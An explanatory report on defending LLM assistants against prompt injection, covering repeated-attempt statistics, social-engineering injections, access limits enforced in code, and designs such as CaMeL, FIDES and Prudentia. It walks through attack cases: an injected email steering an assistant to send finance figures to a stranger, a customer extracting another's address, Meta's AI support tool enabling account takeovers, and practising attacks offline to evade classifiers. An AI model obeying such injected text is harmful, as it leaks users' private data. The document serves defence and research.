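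OpenAI's numbers also need caution because it trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses the same attacker in its internal injection tests. A model tends to do well against an attacker it trained against. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had kept out of training, which better tests whether resistance carries over to new attacks. Outside tests help for the same reason. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems.

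Models have still become better at resisting injected instructions. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models make almost no mistakes on them. But TechRepublic rightly warns that percentages from such tests describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach, which also depends on how often attacks occur and what the assistant can access.

### Repeated attempts

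An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At Astra's 0.21% success rate, that chance would be 19% in 100 attempts and 88% in 1,000.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, and real attempts rarely are. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts that at least one of 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed, but Anthropic measured 78.6%. Working backwards from 78.6% gives a rate of only 0.77% per attempt, far below the measured 17.8%. The most likely explanation is that the test scenarios differed, with attacks succeeding right away in some and failing in all 200 attempts in others.

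The same thing can happen with a rate of 1%. Suppose half of all assistants never obey a certain attack and the other half obey it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeed at least once is

½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

rather than 63%. Independence makes this attacker look stronger than they are, at least against one chosen target. An attacker who doesn't mind whose data they get can simply move on to a weaker assistant.

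Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal, as Deep and colleagues' automated attacker did, should do better than the formula predicts. Defenders can learn too. If the parcel company suspends an account after five flagged messages, Viktor can't reach his hundredth attempt from that account.

The 63% figure is therefore a useful warning against treating 1% as negligible, but a poor forecast for any particular assistant. A curve showing how measured success changes with the number of attempts, like the one for Opus 4.6, is more useful than a single rate.

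### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Early injections could be blunt commands on a web page. As models learned to resist those, attackers began to write text that reads like normal correspondence and gives the model a reason to comply. To recognise such text, a filter has to judge whether its claims are true, often without the necessary facts. OpenAI concludes that detection becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and that developers should limit the damage an assistant can do when an injection succeeds.

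OpenAI's example is an email reported by outside researchers in 2025. It looked like a routine message about office work, and the attack worked against ChatGPT in 50% of tests when the user asked it to research the day's emails. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, and the figure covers only one email, one request and a model that is now old. Still, it shows that an injected text could work without looking technical. Most of the contest entries that Damianakis and Psounis analysed also used social engineering.

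Filtering differs somewhat from lie detection because a filter can judge the request in a message without judging whether the explanation is true. A request to email an employee's home address to an outside website is suspicious either way, and Rahman and Kim's detector succeeded by looking for requests of that kind.

OpenAI's point applies again when honest messages ask for the same thing as malicious ones. A payroll company may email the manager to request a new employee's address, and the manager may want the assistant to supply it. An attacker can send a nearly identical request. The difference is whether the manager's firm really uses that payroll company, which is recorded in a supplier list and not in the email. A filter that reads only the email must therefore block both requests or pass both, however intelligent it becomes.

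OpenAI compares the assistant to a human support agent who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the agent, so the employer caps the refunds instead of relying on the agent to spot every lie. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

The comparison leaves out that a customer who fools one human agent has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. The parcel company's assistant is the same model in every chat, so a story that works once may work in a thousand chats by the next day.

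### Raising the attacker's cost

Despite these failures, an imperfect defence can still be useful. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. That is about 27 at GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77% and about 476 at Astra's 0.21%. Suppose each attempt takes €5 worth of a person's time and the data is worth €1,000. The expected cost is then about €133 against Sol and €2,380 against Astra, so attacking Astra is not worthwhile.

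Many attackers also don't adapt. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page and waits for assistants to read it doesn't learn which defence stopped it. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Filters and trained models may stop most of these injections, and the adaptive tests provide no evidence against this.

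A classifier that a determined attacker could eventually evade may still reveal the repeated attempts. A single flagged email is hard to find among 9,999 false alarms, but fifty from the same sender stand out.

The reply is weaker where an attacker can practise unseen. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product comes with the same prompts and workflows for every customer, so an attacker can study a copy offline. The same is true of any widely sold assistant. The attacker can make the 476 attempts on their own copy, where no one else sees an alarm, and send the victim only the one that worked. It may not work again, since the model's replies vary and the victim's context is different, but its chance of success is far better than 0.21%.

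Automation weakens this protection further. If a program makes each attempt for €0.10, 476 attempts cost about €48, and stealing data worth €1,000 becomes profitable again. Resistance alone would make that attack unprofitable only if it failed in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts (0.01%).

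## Limiting what a deceived chatbot can read and send

An attacker who can make enough attempts will probably deceive a chatbot, so developers also need limits that hold when the model follows the wrong instructions. Ordinary code has to enforce these limits, because a limit that depends on the model fails when the model is deceived. The simplest limits restrict what the chatbot can read.

### Access decided outside the model

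Viktor obtained Ana's address because the model supplied a customer number and the application accepted it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests making it impossible for the model in a customer service chatbot to access another user's data during a session. The parcel company can do this by removing the customer number from the parcel tool's inputs. The login system already identifies the customer, so the application can add the number itself when the model requests the tool, leaving the model no field in which to enter a different one.

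The company can also move the check into the database. When Ana logs in, the application gets a temporary credential that gives access only to her rows, and uses it instead of the broad service account. A bug in one of the tools then can't expose her neighbour's data, because the database rejects the query.

Either way, a deceived model can reach only one customer record instead of 200,000, so preventing this leak no longer depends on whether the model resists 90% or 99.99% of injections.

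Retrieval needs the same treatment. Each document in the store gets a list of who may read it, which is everyone for a help page and only the sender for a support email. Suppose the store holds 300 help pages and 50,000 emails, four of them sent by Ana. When she asks a question, the application searches only the 304 documents she may read. It filters before searching because, if it searched everything and then removed forbidden passages from the two closest matches, both might be other customers' emails, and the model would get no passages at all.

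The filter applies the permissions it copied, even if they are wrong or out of date. If the company withdraws access to a document but the store keeps the old list, the assistant will keep quoting it.

### When the system does not establish who is asking

These limits depend on knowing who the user is. In spring 2026, outsiders took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool Meta had built for locked-out users. The tool could have a password reset link sent to an email address the user supplied. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system failed to check whether the address belonged to the account. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

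The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach occurred on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* names the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the reported victims. It adds that the true total may be lower, because Meta may have counted owners who had legitimately used their own accounts.

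Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code. If so, nobody had to deceive a model, and the case is a failure of authentication, which is an infrastructure control. It still shows that a chatbot's security depends on the code behind it. Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users log in again through a security check. Before relaunching the tool, it planned to make the system compare the supplied address with the one on the account, a check that a better model would not have replaced.

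Customer service bots at other companies had related faults. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports on a talk that Inti De Ceukelaire gave at the security conference DEF CON 34. In a few weekends, he earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws. Some bots answered or acted on emails without verifying that the account's owner had sent them. In the worst cases, one bot disclosed a customer's data to somebody else, and another sent a deceptive message from the company's support address.

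Heaton (2026) concludes in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that a sender's address does not prove who sent a message, and advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and check each one separately. The parcel company could let its assistant answer general questions by email but require a login before sharing anything from a customer's record.

Assistants inside a company can have the opposite fault, where the system identifies the user but doesn't apply that user's permissions. Beede, in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, tested two workplace assistants for a month and found that they acted with the permissions of powerful service accounts rather than those of the employee making the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions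 are authorised.

### Separating the planner from untrusted text

Giving the manager's inbox assistant only the manager's access doesn't protect it, because the manager is allowed to read both the finance department's message and the stranger's. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant would have only the stranger's privileges, so it couldn't open the finance message. The rule is safe, but it would prevent the assistant from summarizing the day's mail.

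The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps the assistant more useful. A privileged model receives the manager's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the software stores it under a name such as SUMMARY and shows the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then request "send SUMMARY to Lena", and the software inserts the text as it sends the message.

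Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this among six patterns that share one principle. Once a model has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The table applies the six patterns to the parcel company.

| Pattern | Example | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of several fixed actions, such as sending the tracking link, and never sees the result | Make it pick the wrong action |
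| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change the wording of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each complaint and answers only "damaged" or "not damaged"; code counts the answers | Get one complaint miscounted |
| Dual model | A quarantined model summarises complaints for a planner that cannot see the text | Falsify the summary |
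| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application turns a question into a database query, then removes the question before the model words the reply | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

The first pattern gives the strongest protection but the least flexible assistant. A customer whose problem isn't on the list gets no help. Context minimisation helps against someone like Viktor, who puts hostile text in his own question. Planning ahead gives no protection if the attacker writes the request the model plans from.

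Using two models is not enough to keep data confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this with a machine-checked analysis of one plan for answering email. The quarantined model could read private notes, an injection made it quote them in its draft, and the plan sent the draft as designed. When the data was labeled and the labels were checked before sending, no message quoting the notes went out, whatever the quarantined model wrote.

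### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with labels of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the model has received any untrusted content. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

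One of their sample programs reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. A hostile message in the channel couldn't add a step to this program, but it could supply a false address. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would block that note. It would also block the note if the address were correct, because the interpreter tracks only where the address came from. The assistant would have to get the address from the company directory or ask the user.

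*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox permitting email will also let through a plausible email full of confidential data. A firewall has the same limitation. CaMeL instead allows or blocks each message based on where its contents came from.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks some policies before the program starts. If a rule requires approval before a certain step and the program contains no approval, CaMeLoT rejects the program and sends the reason to the privileged model so that it can write a better one. Without this check, CaMeL might detect the problem only at the last step, after running all the others.

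### One email request through FIDES

FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose each step as it goes. It gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.

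Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail and send the summary to Lena, a deputy. There are two emails. Farid in finance has sent the quarterly figures to the manager and Lena, and a stranger has sent a message with an injection that tries to get those figures sent to the stranger's own address. FIDES can take the readers of an email to be its sender and recipients, which gives these labels:

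| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | T | Anyone |
| Farid's email | U | Farid, manager, Lena |
| Stranger's email | U | Stranger, manager |
| Summary of both emails | U | Manager |

Farid's email is untrusted because this company, like the tests of FIDES, assumes that the text of any email may contain an injection. The summary's readers are the people listed in both rows above it, so the manager is the only one.

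A tool call that sends data d to recipients R has to satisfy at least one of two rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

1. Trusted action: the planner chose the call and its recipients in a context that contains only trusted data.
2. Permitted flow: R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may read the data.

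The planner starts in a trusted context because that context contains only the manager's request. It calls the mail-reading tool. Both emails are less trusted than the context, so FIDES stores their text in variables and shows the planner the variables' names. The planner has a quarantined model summarise the emails, and the summary goes into a third variable. The planner then requests that this variable be sent to Lena. The request meets the first rule because both the decision to send and the recipient come from the manager, so the summary goes out.

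Now suppose that the planner opens the stranger's email instead of leaving it in its variable. Its context becomes untrusted, and the injection persuades it to request this call:

send(to = stranger, message = Farid's email)

The call does not satisfy the first rule because the planner decided on it in an untrusted context. It does not satisfy the second because the stranger is not among Farid, the manager and Lena. The software refuses the call and reports the refusal to the planner, which can continue with the rest of the task. However persuasive the stranger's email was, it made no difference because neither rule depends on the wording.

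A company with stricter needs can require both rules. It would then block the summary for Lena too, because she isn't allowed to read the stranger's email. The manager could instead ask for a summary of Farid's message alone, which Lena is allowed to read.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from an email before it can act, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer, but it can't fit instructions into one bit, so a policy may accept the answer where it would reject free text. However, about 33 yes-or-no answers can convey a ten-digit telephone number, so a policy should also limit how many answers it accepts.

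### Security, task completion and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injections planted in the data. An unprotected assistant running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. FIDES without its rules allowed 21. With the rules on, none succeeded, and this held for a basic assistant with labels as well as for FIDES. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues inspected by hand and reclassified, for example because the rules had in fact blocked the action.)

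The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each assistant completed when nobody attacked it.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four columns, FIDES lowered the task completion rate by about 34 percentage points, from 84% to 50%. Much of this loss came from the model's difficulty working with variables. FIDES completed 63.5% of the office tasks even with the rules off, so the rules accounted for only 4.5 of the 16 points lost there. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and left the rules off, FIDES came within 6.3% of the basic assistant. Both models are old now, and current ones should manage variables better still.

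CaMeL did worse in a comparison from June 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival system of the same name, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the result. CaMeL's performance also depends on how developers describe the tools. Its planner writes the whole program before any tool returns a result, so it needs a description of the form each result will take, which AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that it needed these details to complete a reasonable share of tasks, and describes adding them as a modest, one-time job.

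CaMeL also uses more computing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant for the median AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an assistant that operated a computer's graphical interface under CaMeL cost $5.40 for 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, or about 32 cents a task. An additional check of the screen's contents raised the total to $11.57. These amounts are small compared with the harm from a leaked mailbox, but a company with 50,000 chats a day would notice if its bill nearly tripled.

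Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, object to how such comparisons measure usefulness. A real assistant without labels usually asks a person before it does anything consequential, so its 84% assumes that someone is always available to approve. They therefore counted approvals. Their system, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but gives the planner the rules so that it can look for a plan that complies. The results below are for o3-mini, another OpenAI model, on AgentDojo.

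| Assistant | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure the labels make an assistant more useful, because they show when it can safely act without approval. The argument is sound for companies that would otherwise require approval. It is weaker for a user who has turned approvals off and accepts the risk, and the first table is the relevant one for that user.

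On WASP, a benchmark for assistants that use a web browser, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval and completed at least as many tasks as the basic assistant. But the users' tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, neither of which requires the assistant to act on what a stranger has written.

### What the guarantees exclude

None of these designs guarantees a correct answer. The stranger's email could make the quarantined model omit Farid's figures from the summary or invent new ones, and FIDES would deliver the result to Lena. The planner can also misinterpret the manager's request without any attack. Kolluri and colleagues exclude both kinds of error from their guarantee. They also exclude direct injection and hostile instructions in tool descriptions, because they assume that the user and the tools are trustworthy. The parcel company can't assume that Viktor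 is trustworthy, so it still has to restrict his session to his own data.

Data can also leak through an action that the trusted-action rule permits. If the manager asks the assistant to answer the stranger's question using recent mail, the rule allows a reply to the stranger because the manager chose the recipient. A quarantined model that has read both the question and Farid's figures could put the figures in that reply. The permitted-flow rule would block this if the company required it as well. Costa and colleagues let a company require both rules or only the trusted-action rule. Under the trusted-action rule alone, the manager's instruction counts as permission to disclose whatever the reply contains.

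An observer can also infer confidential information from the assistant's actions. Suppose the assistant sends Lena a reminder only if Farid's email mentions a loss. The reminder contains no figures, but anyone who learns that it was sent learns that there was a loss. FIDES tracks data that the assistant copies, but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking it would forbid almost any outside action after the assistant had read something confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds the same leak in a labelled plan that branches on private data, and notes that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that a refusal can also reveal information, because whether the rules blocked an attempt can depend on a secret.

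These defenses also depend on correct labels and policies. FIDES infers an email's readers from its address lines, but someone may have shared the message more widely. CaMeL's policies are written tool by tool, and *SPA* (2026) observes that the guarantees of such systems depend on each policy being correct and complete. If a developer adds a calendar tool and forgets that invitations go to outside guests, the chatbot can leak data through an invitation even when the data is labeled correctly.

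### Human confirmation

A person can still approve a call that the rules block. Human approval is also the usual remedy in Meta's Rule of Two for an assistant that needs all three of the rule's risky properties. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. It needs the user's confirmation before it makes a reservation, and it may not visit web addresses it composed itself.

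Approval works only if the person reads what they approve. Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which frequent requests train people to accept without looking. In a hypothetical example, a manager who gets five requests a day catches 95% of the hostile ones, and one who gets a hundred catches half. Out of 20 hostile requests, the first manager would let one through and the second would let through ten. A design that asks less often can therefore be safer, even though a person sees fewer of its actions.

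A careful reader can be deceived as well. De Ceukelaire found cases in which the employee and the AI agent saw different content in the same message, so the employee approved something that looked harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user may miss data concealed in a draft, and that checking a draft is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen. The approval screen should therefore use the tool call to show what the software is about to send and to whom. Kolluri and colleagues suggest adding the labels, which an attacker can't alter, so the manager sees "recipient chosen after reading a stranger's email" next to the address.

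Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text rather than approve each action. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user confirms once that the email is trustworthy, and the assistant carries out all ten. This makes a mistake more harmful, because endorsing the email also endorses any malicious instruction the user overlooks in it.

### Logs

Logs can reveal an attack that the limits have stopped or missed. David C advises recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls may expose them early.

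Limits enforced in code make such logs more informative. Viktor's original leak left only an ordinary line in the database log. When FIDES refuses to send Farid's figures to an outside address, the refusal records that something went wrong, and the labels show which email the planner had read. Many refusals will still be innocent, such as when strict rules withhold a summary from Lena, so it makes sense for security staff to start with those involving outside recipients.

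None of this helps unless someone reads the log. The Instagram breach was discovered 44 days after it began, although a daily count of reset links sent to addresses new to the account might have exposed it much sooner. Complete logs also contain copies of the addresses and figures that the company is trying to protect, so they need access limits at least as strict as the database's.

### Whether the limits cost too much

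One objection to these designs is that they take away what people want from an assistant, the ability to read anything and act on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think a general-purpose assistant built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful assistants can. David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

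The objection is stronger for some kinds of work than others. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the choice of actions depends on what the assistant reads along the way. It did in only 5% of the office tasks, compared with 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. A planner that never sees the emails could therefore, in principle, complete most office tasks. Many banking tasks consisted of opening a file and following its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES blocked these, which Costa and colleagues count as the intended result because the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

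David C's answer is persuasive for such payments when they are unsupervised, but it is less helpful to a company whose staff already pay bills from emailed files and are sometimes deceived themselves. That company needs to know whether the assistant would lose more money than the staff do, and it can limit the loss in the same way for both. If the parcel company follows OpenAI's comparison with a human support agent and caps automatic refunds at €20 each and one a month per customer, a customer who deceives the assistant every time gains at most €240 a year.

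No such cap limits the harm from leaking Ana's home address. Once Viktor has the address, the company can't take it back or pay a fixed sum to undo the harm. A company can therefore let a model that is sometimes deceived handle small refunds, but it needs a rule in code to ensure the model can't access other people's addresses.
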